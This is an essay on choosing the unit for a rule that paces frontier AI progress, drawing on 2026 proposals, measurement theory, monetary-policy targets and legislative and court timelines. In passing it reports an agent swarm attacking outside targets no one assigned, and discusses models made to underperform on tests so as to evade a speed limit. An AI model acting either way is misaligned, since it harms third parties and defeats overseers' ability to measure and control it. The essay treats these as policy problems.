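# Choosing the Unit for a Rule That Paces AI Progress

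## What a pacing rule is and why its unit matters

A pacing rule is meant to control how fast artificial intelligence (AI) advances without stopping it. It would bind the "frontier" companies, the few whose models are the most capable, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Company leaders, researchers and lawmakers put forward several versions in 2026, and every version has to count something. A legislature's order that a company go half as fast means nothing until someone has decided what the company must halve. The candidates are the computing power that goes into training, scores on tests, the length of task a model can finish, the months a company waits before it uses a new model, the jobs and money that AI moves, and the accidents it causes.

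*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability arrive in a given jurisdiction. The goal is therefore a date, but the rule itself will usually be written in some other unit, so whoever drafts it has to guess how a limit in that unit will affect the date.

### Pacing and pausing

Calls to halt AI development go back at least to 2023, and pacing is partly a reply to them. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) regards a pause as a blunder because whoever halts progress may have to resume it later from a worse position. Leicht uses pacing to mean choosing the speed of progress, going faster while security and resilience look adequate and slower when more acceleration would overwhelm institutions. Leicht also distinguishes pacing from safety law. Someone could want strict safety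 tests for every model without caring how quickly models improve, or could oppose such tests and still want slower progress so that society has time to react.

Supporters of pacing disagree about how fast AI should progress more than their shared term suggests. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants companies to improve their models less quickly than they do now. Dean Ball, a policy writer who also supports pacing, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, according to a remark quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. A rule that satisfied Ball could permit an acceleration that Amodei wants to prevent. Nobody can tell how far apart they are until both give a number for the rate they want, which requires choosing a unit.

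### The proposals of 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A few days later it had 1,324 signers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). The signers warned that AI systems which automate AI research might advance capabilities faster than people can understand or control, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, so that the tools would be available if a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

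Others soon asked for more than tools. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework immediately. That same month, Amodei (2026) made the case at length in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for a change of mind. The first is that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which people use AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, reports one sign of RSI: the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. The second reason is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets that no one had told them to attack. Amodei thinks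 a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage.

According to the essay, Amodei saw little sense in slowing down in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers would have had little to study in the time they gained. Current models show plenty of what can go wrong, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability would now greatly reduce the risk.

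The September plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to legislation and named five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarizes:

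1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or third parties they license, test frontier models, and the government can block a release or an internal training run.
3. Evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" prevents full RSI, perhaps through a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build its successors.
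5. The law moderates the rate at which capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei had earlier suggested two methods for that last principle, a limit on compute for capabilities research and a block on models that reach certain capability levels without matching safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei now prefers the block because he thinks it rewards companies for making models safer and not just for going slower. Parekh adds that the block, combined with the government's testing powers, comes close to a license to train.

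Hours later OpenAI published its own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Parekh points out that OpenAI names no government role, waiting period or enforcement.

### Who objects

Some critics accuse the companies that ask for regulation of "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry is steering its own regulation toward rules that suit the companies already on top. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has faced this accusation. O'Callahan, who signed the July letter, answers in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every signer O'Callahan knows is sincere. That may well be true, but a rule that sincere people ask for can still favor the companies they work for. A better test is how much discretion the rule leaves. The AI Futures Project concedes that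 a government could abuse a regime based on judgments of risk to punish a company it dislikes, whereas a slowdown that restricts compute would affect all frontier companies alike. The strength of the accusation therefore depends partly on which unit the rule uses.

Other opponents doubt the premise. Leicht notes that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has expressed doubts about RSI, and Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is also skeptical of it. If they are right, the most urgent reason for pacing no longer applies. The AI Futures Project replies that for at least one kind of rule, a ban on using the newest models for AI research, little is lost if those models barely speed research up.

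On the other side, some people think pacing is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Häggström first took Amodei to be proposing a speed of 50 km/h, but revised the figure to 85 after reading that Anthropic would begin with a 14-day wait.

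### Thresholds and speed limits

Leicht divides ways of pacing AI progress into three kinds. Input limits reduce the resources, chiefly compute, that go into AI development. Safety gates require developers to meet a safety standard before they go further. Speed limits cap how much progress is allowed at a time. Leicht would combine all three in sequence, and notes that input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, though they are also fairly easy to game. On Leicht's reading, even Sacks comes close to an input limit, since skepticism about RSI suggests spending more compute on products and less on research.

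Each of these kinds can take the form of a threshold or a speed limit. A threshold is a fixed level of some quantity that triggers a duty or a stop when a developer crosses it. A speed limit caps how much the quantity may increase in a given period. If *q*(*t*) is the quantity in year *t*, a threshold *Q* applies once *q*(*t*) ≥ *Q*, while a speed limit *r* requires *q*(*t* + 1) − *q*(*t*) ≤ *r* in every year.

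If a developer's best model scores 60 on some scale, a threshold at 100 would not stop a jump to 99 overnight. A speed limit of 10 points a year would forbid that jump, but it would let the developer reach 100 after four years with no safeguards. The speed limit protects against sudden progress and the threshold against unreadiness.

It isn't always clear whether a proposal is a pacing rule. Amodei's waiting period is called a speed limit, but it delays a model's use in research without capping how much better the next model may be. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, describes OpenAI's plan as having "evolving limits" and successive capability thresholds, and considers it a fancy way of setting no limits. Successive thresholds do slow progress if each takes time to clear, but the pace then depends on how quickly the safety work gets done.

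A threshold can also be set on a rate. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one in Anthropic's safety policy. It applies when capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it, based on an investigation by the evaluation group METR. Crossing the threshold triggers a duty under the policy but does not by itself slow progress.

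### From compute to institutions

Each proposed unit corresponds to a step in a causal chain. A developer spends compute and gets a trained model. Testers measure what the model can do. The developer deploys it, people use it, and their use has economic effects and causes some harm. Legislatures, courts and other institutions respond to those effects, usually late.

| Stage | What a rule could count there | Who sets it |
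|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training compute: the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model | The developer, directly |
| Trained model | Pretraining loss: how badly the model predicts unseen text before later training | The developer, within what its methods allow |
| Measured capability | Benchmark scores; a capability index that combines many of them; task horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate | No one directly |
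| Deployment | Adoption and use | The developer and its customers |
| Economic effect and harm | Output, wages, jobs; the number of harmful events | No one |
| Institutional response | Laws, judgments, retraining programs | The institutions, at their own speed |

Compute is a control variable, meaning that those under the rule can set it directly. A company knows roughly how many operations a training run will use before starting it, and an auditor can check the number. Job losses and harms are outcome variables, which society cares about but no one can set directly. A cap on annual job losses would directly target what a labor ministry worries about, but no company could know in advance whether it was about to break the rule, and the model responsible would be in use long before the figures came in.

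The problem with limiting the stage that is easiest to control is that each stage in the chain only loosely determines the next. Better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. A company can keep a capable model to itself for months, or customers can take years to find a use for it. The stages also don't always happen in order. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before any deployment, and a model used inside a laboratory affects the start of the chain by improving the next model. The changes that courts and legislatures have to deal with could therefore speed up even if a cap on compute held perfectly.

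Those institutions take time to produce a working response to a change in the world. This institutional lag is a large part of the reason for pacing AI progress. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on giving society time to "harden" around new capabilities. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likens political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Leicht argues that lawmaking becomes difficult once passing a bill takes longer than a model generation, and that a regulator who relies on quarterly reports may miss a great deal between two of them.

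### Two equal rules that come apart

Suppose a regulator wants to limit growth in effective compute to fourfold a year. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so that equal amounts give roughly equal capability. In this hypothetical example, better algorithms double the effective compute from each operation every year. One drafter caps the growth of training compute at twofold a year, since 2 × 2 = 4. Another caps the growth of effective compute at fourfold a year. The two rules are equally strict when they take effect.

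Then AI takes over more of the research, and algorithms begin to improve eightfold a year. Under the cap on training compute, effective compute now grows 2 × 8 = 16-fold a year, so the pace goes from two doublings a year to four even though every company is following the rule. Under the cap on effective compute, it still grows fourfold, and a company that wants to make full use of the new algorithms has to halve its training compute.

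Something similar happens with rules that people have proposed. The AI Futures Project compared two of them. One limits the share of compute that companies may spend on capabilities research, and the other allows only models at least nine months old to assist AI research. In its modeling, the age rule gave faster progress than the compute limit at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones. A government that cares most about slowing the late stages would therefore choose the age rule, while one that wants to slow progress now would choose the compute limit.

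### The missing speedometer

Supporters of pacing admit that they lack a measure. The July signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). A sympathetic commenter named Nick, whom Mowshowitz quotes, preferred the idea of pacing to a pause but had "no idea" how to do it or how to measure the speed limit. Leicht says that no one in the debate knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack things that supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive.

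Proposals since then have used different units. Anthropic published metrics for the speed of AI development in September (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*), but Amodei's proposed limit on RSI is measured in days. According to Downes, OpenAI points to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The AI Futures Project would start with shares of compute and adjust them by a capability index. It wants to limit risk, and considers even a well-measured pace an imperfect proxy for it.

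## What a unit must do to carry a speed limit

A speed limit of ten points a year makes sense only if ten points is the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. On many scales it isn't, and we can't tell from the numbers alone. Companies must also be able to control what the unit measures, regulators must be able to measure it in time to act, and it must stay tied to the changes that society wants to slow down. Central banks ran into most of these problems decades ago, when they tried to control inflation by limiting the growth of the money supply.

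### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing what they represent. Three of the types matter for pacing rules.

| Scale | Rescaling it allows | What the numbers show | Example | Rule it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Which thing has more | Hardness of minerals | A threshold |
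| Interval | *x*′ = *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | Also how the gaps compare in size | Celsius temperature, calendar dates | "No more than X a year" |
| Ratio | *x*′ = *ax*, with *a* > 0 | Also how many times more | Length, duration, a count of operations | "No more than double in a year" |

The kinds of limit a scale can support depend on the rescaling it allows. If *f* is any increasing function, a score passes *Q* exactly when *f*(score) passes *f*(*Q*), so a threshold works even on an ordinal scale. A limit on yearly gains works on an interval scale because (*ax*₂ + *b*) − (*ax*₁ + *b*) = *a*(*x*₂ − *x*₁). A limit of *r* becomes a limit of *ar*, and a company breaks it in the same years. A limit on multiples also needs a true zero. Going from 10 to 20 °C doubles the Celsius value, but the same change in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68, a rise of 36%.

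To see how a yearly limit fails on an ordinal scale, suppose a company's best model completes 50% of a set of tasks, and its successors over the next three years complete 80%, 95% and 99%. We could score them by success rate or by "nines of reliability", a scale that METR describes in a review of capability metrics. If *p* is the success rate, the number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − *p*), so 90% is one nine and 99% is two.

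| Year | Success rate | Gain in percentage points | Nines | Gain in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 0.30 | – |
| 1 | 80% | 30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 95% | 15 | 1.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 99% | 4 | 2.00 | 0.70 |

Both scales put the four models in the same order, but progress slows every year when measured by success rate and speeds up every year when measured in nines. The company would exceed a limit of 20 percentage points a year only in the first year, and a limit of 0.65 nines a year only in the third. METR thinks the right scale depends on what the user values, since going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%.

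If we know only how four models rank, any four increasing numbers represent them equally well, including numbers whose gaps are all smaller than the legal limit. A limit of "no more than X a year" then rules out nothing, because whoever assigns the numbers can decide whether a company has complied.

### The case that AI capability has no such scale

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that every current measure of AI capability has this problem. The argument runs roughly as follows:

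1. Claims about how fast AI is improving need an interval scale of capability. Claims about multiples, such as "ten times better", need a ratio scale.
2. A score reaches capability in two hops, first from the measurement to the thing it measures, and then from that thing to what people actually care about.
3. A ranking survives loose hops. The sizes of gaps survive only if both hops are nearly as tight as a law of nature.
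4. Every available measure of AI has at least one loose hop.
5. The measures can therefore show that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

Lewis illustrates the hops with sport. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 meters is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because a stopwatch measures running time very well and running time is nearly all that people mean by "fast". A footballer's running speed is just as easy to measure but is only loosely related to how good the footballer is, so the second hop fails. A test of ball control fails at the first hop, because equal differences in score may not reflect equal differences in control.

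Lewis defends the fourth premise by going through the candidates. Benchmark scores form a ratio scale of scores, but not of ability. A student who gets 6 out of 10 on a math test isn't 50% better at math than a classmate who gets 4. The distances in a capability index depend on the formula its makers chose. On the task-horizon scale, a single update to Anthropic's Claude Opus counts as a bigger advance than everything before it.

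Elo ratings, which chess players use to estimate their odds of beating one another, come closer. The strengths behind the ratings form a ratio scale, on which doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of winning against any opponent. This works for chess because being good at chess is almost the same as winning at it. But most work isn't a contest, and if one coding model beats another 999 times out of 1,000, that doesn't make it a thousand times better at programming.

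The third premise seems right. The fourth is a claim about today's measures, and a better measure might come along. Lewis allows for this by recalling the history of temperature. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagree because the two liquids expand slightly differently, and scientists arrived at a better scale by refining theory and instruments against each other over a long time. But AI researchers have few fixed points like freezing and boiling to calibrate against, and benchmark designers pick tests that suit the current models, so the measure changes as the models do.

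### Does a rule need true intervals?

Lewis criticizes claims about how fast AI is really progressing, but a law can set a speed limit without making such a claim. It can name a test, fix the scoring and forbid gains of more than ten points a year. A company's scores then determine whether it has complied.

Statisticians have argued for decades over a similar question, whether Stevens's scale types should decide which calculations people may perform. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using the types this way because the right calculation depends on what is being asked. They retell a story about a professor who sells numbered football jerseys and is accused of giving the freshmen unusually low numbers. The professor protests that jersey numbers are only labels, but a statistician averages them anyway, since the accusation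 is about the numbers themselves.

A regulator who asks whether a company gained more than ten points is in the statistician's position, but a legislature that asks whether ten points a year leaves the courts enough time to adapt is asking about the world. Mayo-Wilson makes a similar distinction in *Measured Inference*, arguing that even if scale types put no limits on statistics, they would still matter when scientists move from a statistical hypothesis to a broader one.

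So a rule can work without true intervals, and Lewis's conclusion rules out only promises such as "this law will halve the speed of AI progress". But an agreed convention may protect people very unevenly. In the reliability example, a limit of 20 percentage points has no effect once a model is past 80%, because fewer than 20 points remain, yet the last few points may be what persuades customers to let it work unsupervised.

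Someone also has to keep the unit's scale fixed. Lewis notes that the research group Epoch AI once scored the model GPT-5 at 2.7 on its capability index and now scores it at 150, because Epoch changed how it sets the scale. A ten-point limit would have been practically no limit on the old scale.

A speed limit might not even need numbers. Lewis points out that people can often compare gaps they can't measure. For example, the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. A rule could likewise forbid any yearly advance bigger than the gap between two named models. But gaps of similar size are hard to compare, and those are the cases companies would take to court.

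### Intermediate targets

A central bank wants stable prices and full employment but can't set either. It does control tools such as its purchases and sales of government bonds. Other variables, such as the amount of money in the economy, lie between the tools and the goals. Economists call these variables intermediate targets when the bank aims at them for the sake of its goals. Benchmark scores would also be an intermediate target if a rule limited them, since nobody wants low scores for their own sake.

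*Optimal Choice of Monetary Policy Instruments in a Simple Stochastic Macro Model* (Poole, 1970) examines whether a central bank should fix the interest rate or the money stock, since it can't set them independently. In an economy without surprises, the choice makes no difference, because each interest rate goes with one money stock and both lead to the same national income. When there are surprises, the better choice depends on where they come from.

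If the bank fixes the money stock and people suddenly spend more, interest rates rise and restrain the boom. A fixed interest rate would do nothing to restrain it. But when people suddenly want to hold more money, fixing the money stock makes interest rates rise and needlessly lowers income. If the bank fixes the interest rate instead, it supplies the extra money and income doesn't change.

The same reasoning works for AI in a simple model where capability grows each year by *c* + *a*, with *c* coming from compute and *a* from better algorithms. Testers observe *c* + *a* + *e*, where *e* is the error in their tests and averages zero. The regulator wants growth of *g*, and companies always go up to the limit.

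- If the regulator fixes *c* at *g* minus the average of *a*, growth misses *g* by however much the algorithms surprise everyone. The average squared miss, which is how Poole scores a policy, is the variance of *a*.
- If the regulator fixes the test result at *g*, growth misses *g* by the error in the tests, and the average squared miss is the variance of *e*.

Compute is therefore a better unit than test results only when algorithms are more predictable than tests. That is why the caps on training compute and effective compute in the earlier example diverged. The best unit can also change over time, as Poole found for money. If AI takes over research on algorithms, *a* may become much harder to predict, which favors tests. If companies learn to do badly on the tests on purpose, *e* grows, which favors compute.

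Poole's model also suggests why a central bank would target something other than its goal. Figures on money and interest rates are available continuously, while figures on income arrive late. If income figures arrived immediately and policy took effect immediately, the bank could keep adjusting policy until income was right. According to later textbooks on monetary policy, the bank must be able to measure an intermediate target quickly and accurately, control it, and predict its effect on the goal.

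Under a pacing rule, a company has to know before it trains or releases a model whether doing so would break the limit, and the regulator has to be able to check. The faster the measured quantity grows, the sooner the regulator needs the figures. If the quantity grows by *g* a year and the figures arrive *L* years late, it has moved by *g* × *L* before the regulator can react. A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold during a one-year delay.

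Timeliness often conflicts with relevance. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends tracking how people use AI and how it affects the economy, but concedes that such data are slower and harder to collect. Lewis also thinks economic measures may be the least bad, because it is obvious why a doubling of unemployment would matter. But a regulator who waited for unemployment to double would be too late to slow the AI progress that caused it.

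### Goodhart's law and the money supply

A unit can pass all these tests when a law takes effect and later fail them because of the law. Goodhart's law, as the economist Charles Goodhart first worded it in 1975, holds that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (repeated in Goodhart 2006). What happened to money-supply targets became the standard example.

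In the 1960s and 1970s, the view spread that money growth was closely linked to spending and inflation, so limiting money growth would restrain both. From 1975, the US Federal Reserve reported annual target ranges for money growth, each 2 to 3 percentage points wide. These were in effect speed limits, though the Fed often missed them. In *Monetary Aggregates and Monetary Policy at the Federal Reserve*, a speech he gave as the Fed's chairman, Bernanke (2006) describes what happened next.

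The narrowest measure, M1, consisted of cash and checking deposits. Just as the Fed adopted its targets, the equations relating M1 to the rest of the economy began to predict faster money growth than occurred. In the early 1980s banks introduced new kinds of accounts, and M1 again became hard to predict. The Fed gave up its M1 targets in 1987. Interest had meanwhile shifted to M2, which also counts savings, but in the early 1990s M2 grew so slowly that a well-known model, left unadjusted, would have forecast deflation for 1991 and 1992. After its legal duty to report ranges for M2 lapsed in 2000, the Fed stopped setting them too.

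Goodhart's law may not explain all this. Bernanke mostly blames deregulation and financial innovation. He thinks the law probably applies less to the United States than to some other countries, because the Fed never systematically exploited the link between money and inflation, except perhaps from 1979 to 1982. If anything, that is worse for pacing, because it means the link between a unit and an outcome can break under very little pressure, and a pacing rule would add a lot.

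On the other hand, the Fed concentrated on money growth in those three years and double-digit inflation ended, although economists dispute how far the policy was really about money. A crude unit might work for a few years before it fails, which could be enough for those who, like Amodei, mainly want an extra year or two.

The Fed's critics also complained about "base drift". When money grew faster than the range allowed, the Fed calculated the next target from the new, higher level, so it never had to undo the excess. A speed limit on AI could have the same problem. Under a limit of 10 points a year, a company that gains 25 points in the first year and 10 in each of the next two ends up 45 points ahead instead of 30, having broken the rule only once. Counting every year's allowance from the original starting point would prevent this.

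Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways a metric can fail when people optimize for it. People may manipulate the metric, but it can also fail without any cheating. It may be correlated with the goal without causing it, so that changing the metric leaves the goal unchanged. Or the two may be correlated over the usual range but not at the extremes.

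A speed limit would give AI companies a reason to manipulate their models' scores downward, whereas they normally want them as high as possible. They could make a model underperform on tests, or neglect the skills that the tests cover while improving the rest. They could also time their releases. Lewis imagines a company with a very strong unreleased model and a scale that counts only rank. Releasing only that model would move the top of the scale up by one place, while releasing a hundred intermediate versions on the way to it would move the top up by a hundred. A limit on places gained would therefore encourage the company to make a single huge jump.

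Regulators have their own reasons to tolerate cheating. *Goodhart's Law* (2018), Goodhart's account of the law's history, warns that authorities who set a target want to show that they have met it, and may ignore manipulation they notice among those they regulate. A government that had promised voters slower AI would face the same temptation.

A pacing rule needs a stable link between its unit and the outside world more than it needs a conveniently shaped one. If layoffs rose with the square of some score, a legislature could allow for it by shrinking the yearly limit as the score climbed. But no schedule of limits would help if the relation changed every time a company launched a new product. The rule's second hop is also easier than the one that worries Lewis, because the link doesn't have to pass through capability in general. It has to reach things like court caseloads, new kinds of fraud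 and lost jobs, and people can check it against records of those.

A unit for a speed limit should therefore pass five tests:

1. **Scale type:** Equal steps count as equal under a convention that the law fixes in advance, and a limit on multiples also has a true zero.
2. **Controllability:** A company can tell beforehand whether it will break the limit, and can avoid doing so.
3. **Timeliness:** The regulator gets the figures while there is still time to act on them.
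4. **Resistance to gaming:** Neither companies nor regulators can easily change the number without changing the pace.
5. **Stable link:** The unit keeps a predictable relation to what legislatures, courts and labor markets experience, even after the rule takes effect.

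## What legislatures, courts and labor markets respond to

Legislators hear about AI when something goes badly wrong or when voters complain, and few of them follow benchmark scores. Judges see it in the cases that people file, and workers and employers notice it when the jobs that exist change. A pacing rule's unit needs a stable link to these events, so choosing the unit requires knowing what they are and how long each institution takes to deal with them.

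### Why legislatures wait for events

In a 1984 book on how problems reach a government's agenda, the political scientist John Kingdon distinguished statistics that track a problem from "focusing events", such as crises and disasters. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues reviewed later research in *During Disaster* (2021) and reported that statistics often fail to get lawmakers' attention. In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and defined focusing events more strictly. Under this definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm to a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers at almost the same time as the public.

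Ordinary AI progress doesn't fit this definition. A capability index rises a few points every few months, and specialists know about each rise well before anyone else. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident fits much better because it was sudden and had an identifiable victim.

Real disasters also differ in their political effects. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress, according to Birkland, and the Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to less change because its effects were intangible and people were already deeply divided over nuclear power. An AI accident could easily resemble Three Mile Island, because television crews can't film a swarm of agents breaking into a server the way they can film a beach covered in oil.

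A single event is often not enough to bring about new policy. DeLeo and colleagues note that opportunities for change tend to arise after people have experienced a problem repeatedly, and that they end once the public and the press move on. School shootings regularly dominate the agenda without leading to new policy, partly because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem.

A statistic that changes fast enough can put an issue on the agenda much as a disaster would, as case counts did during the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014. This complicates the argument for pacing, because slower progress gives lawmakers more time to act but less reason to do so. If AI eliminated a million jobs over ten years, Congress might never take the matter up, whereas the same losses within six months would probably force it to.

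### Long stillness and sudden change

A second body of research, including *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006), explains that lawmaking comes in bursts because a government can't pay attention to everything at once. Specialists in agencies, committees and interest groups handle thousands of issues in parallel and change policy only slightly from year to year. Congress and the president can take up only a few issues at a time, and large changes usually happen when an issue reaches them.

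American crime policy went through such a burst. The federal government played a modest part in it until the late 1960s. Then, as riots spread through many cities, press coverage of crime, congressional hearings and the share of Americans who called crime the country's most important problem rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards the three measures of attention stopped moving together, and the issue returned to specialists.

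Federal budgets show the same pattern. Baumgartner and colleagues examined yearly percentage changes in 60 categories of spending from 1947 to 2003 and found far more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more very large ones than in a bell curve. They compare the process to a sandpile, where grains fall at a steady rate but landslides come in all sizes and at irregular times.

If this is right, a legislature has no fixed institutional lag. The time from a change in AI to a law depends mostly on when the issue gets legislators' attention, and steady pressure doesn't produce a steady response. Leicht predicts something similar for AI, that harmful incidents or the speed of progress itself will at some point alarm politicians. If nobody has worked out a careful way to pace AI by then, Leicht expects politicians to use a blunt one, such as shutting down a laboratory or banning new models. Leicht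 therefore thinks pacing might suit the industry, because it could prevent the kind of shock that leads to a crackdown.

Once an issue gets legislators' attention, a law can follow fairly quickly. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on corporate accounting about eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, and the Dodd–Frank Act on financial regulation 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. But a reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's pacing plan points out that after a statute passes, an agency needs money and staff, and that writing detailed rules and answering public comments on them routinely takes another 12 to 24 months. The reader estimates that a pacing law would take four to six years from the start of the process to an enforceable rule. Another reader replies that Congress has passed emergency bills within days, as it did after the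 attacks of September 11, 2001.

Both could be right, since emergency bills mostly provide money or powers that existing agencies can use at once. A pacing rule would need people who can measure whatever the rule counts, and hiring and training them takes time even in an emergency. A third reader suggests drafting a bill before the next incident, which would shorten the delay before enactment but not the delay after it.

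### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a large AI law takes when no disaster speeds it up. The European Commission proposed it on April 21, 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses and set the heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit.

| Date | Step | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
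| April 21, 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 9, 2023 | Parliament and the member states reach a political agreement | 31 |
| August 1, 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain practices apply | 45 |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| August 2, 2026 | General date of application | 63 |
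| December 2, 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply, after a delay | 79 |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside products apply, after a delay | 87 |

The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, the kind that ChatGPT runs on. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, including a compute threshold and incident reporting for the largest models. ChatGPT's release did no great harm, so it was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, but it was sudden and became widely known at once. The capabilities behind it had been improving for years without prompting lawmakers to add such rules.

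The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU passed a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone them. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, lists new dates that delay the rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the general date of application did not change. The law firm Cooley says the postponement entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline.

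Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains part of the reasoning. Companies needed technical standards and guidelines that turn the AI Act's requirements into concrete procedures, and lawmakers wanted these available before the requirements took effect. The technical work of defining compliance ran late. A pacing rule would depend on the same kind of work, and its unit would be harder to standardize than most of what the Act covers.

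The postponement took only about eight months, from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to publication in July 2026. European lawmakers can evidently move much faster when they face a fixed date and want to relieve companies of a burden, but we can infer little from this about how fast they could impose one.

### California's second attempt

American states have moved faster. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety measures for the largest and most expensive AI models. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. One of his objections was that the bill covered only those models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

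Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener introduced a lighter bill, SB 53, in January 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The successful bill took just under a year from introduction to taking effect, and the whole effort took about 23 months.

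No AI catastrophe preceded SB 53 or the AI Act, so lawmakers don't always need one to act. Both laws came out of the specialist politics that Baumgartner and colleagues describe, in which committees and experts bargain over moderate changes. Neither law limits how fast AI may advance. A rule that did would cost the largest companies far more and attract much more opposition, and the research suggests a legislature needs a shock to make changes of that size.

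### Why courts see AI late

A legislature can hold a hearing on any subject, but a judge has to wait for someone to bring a dispute. A new AI capability doesn't reach a court until someone uses it, it harms someone, and the person harmed sues. Judges therefore respond to the number of cases AI produces and to how many of them raise questions that no earlier case has answered.

In the year to June 2026, the median civil case in a federal district court ended 6.9 months after filing, according to U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile*. For cases that went to trial, the median time from filing to trial was 33.7 months.

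The median for all cases can mislead. A year earlier it was about three times as high, at 22.5 months, because a single district in northern Florida closed 148,428 cases that had been open for a median of almost four years. These made up 42% of all the cases in U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* for the year to September 2025. The time to trial barely changed, from 34.1 to 33.7 months, and is probably a better guide to how long a contested question takes. But only 1,462 of the 355,243 cases in the table, or about one in 243, ended during a trial. In the Northern District of California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, the median was 7.7 months for all cases and 36.9 months for those that ended at trial.

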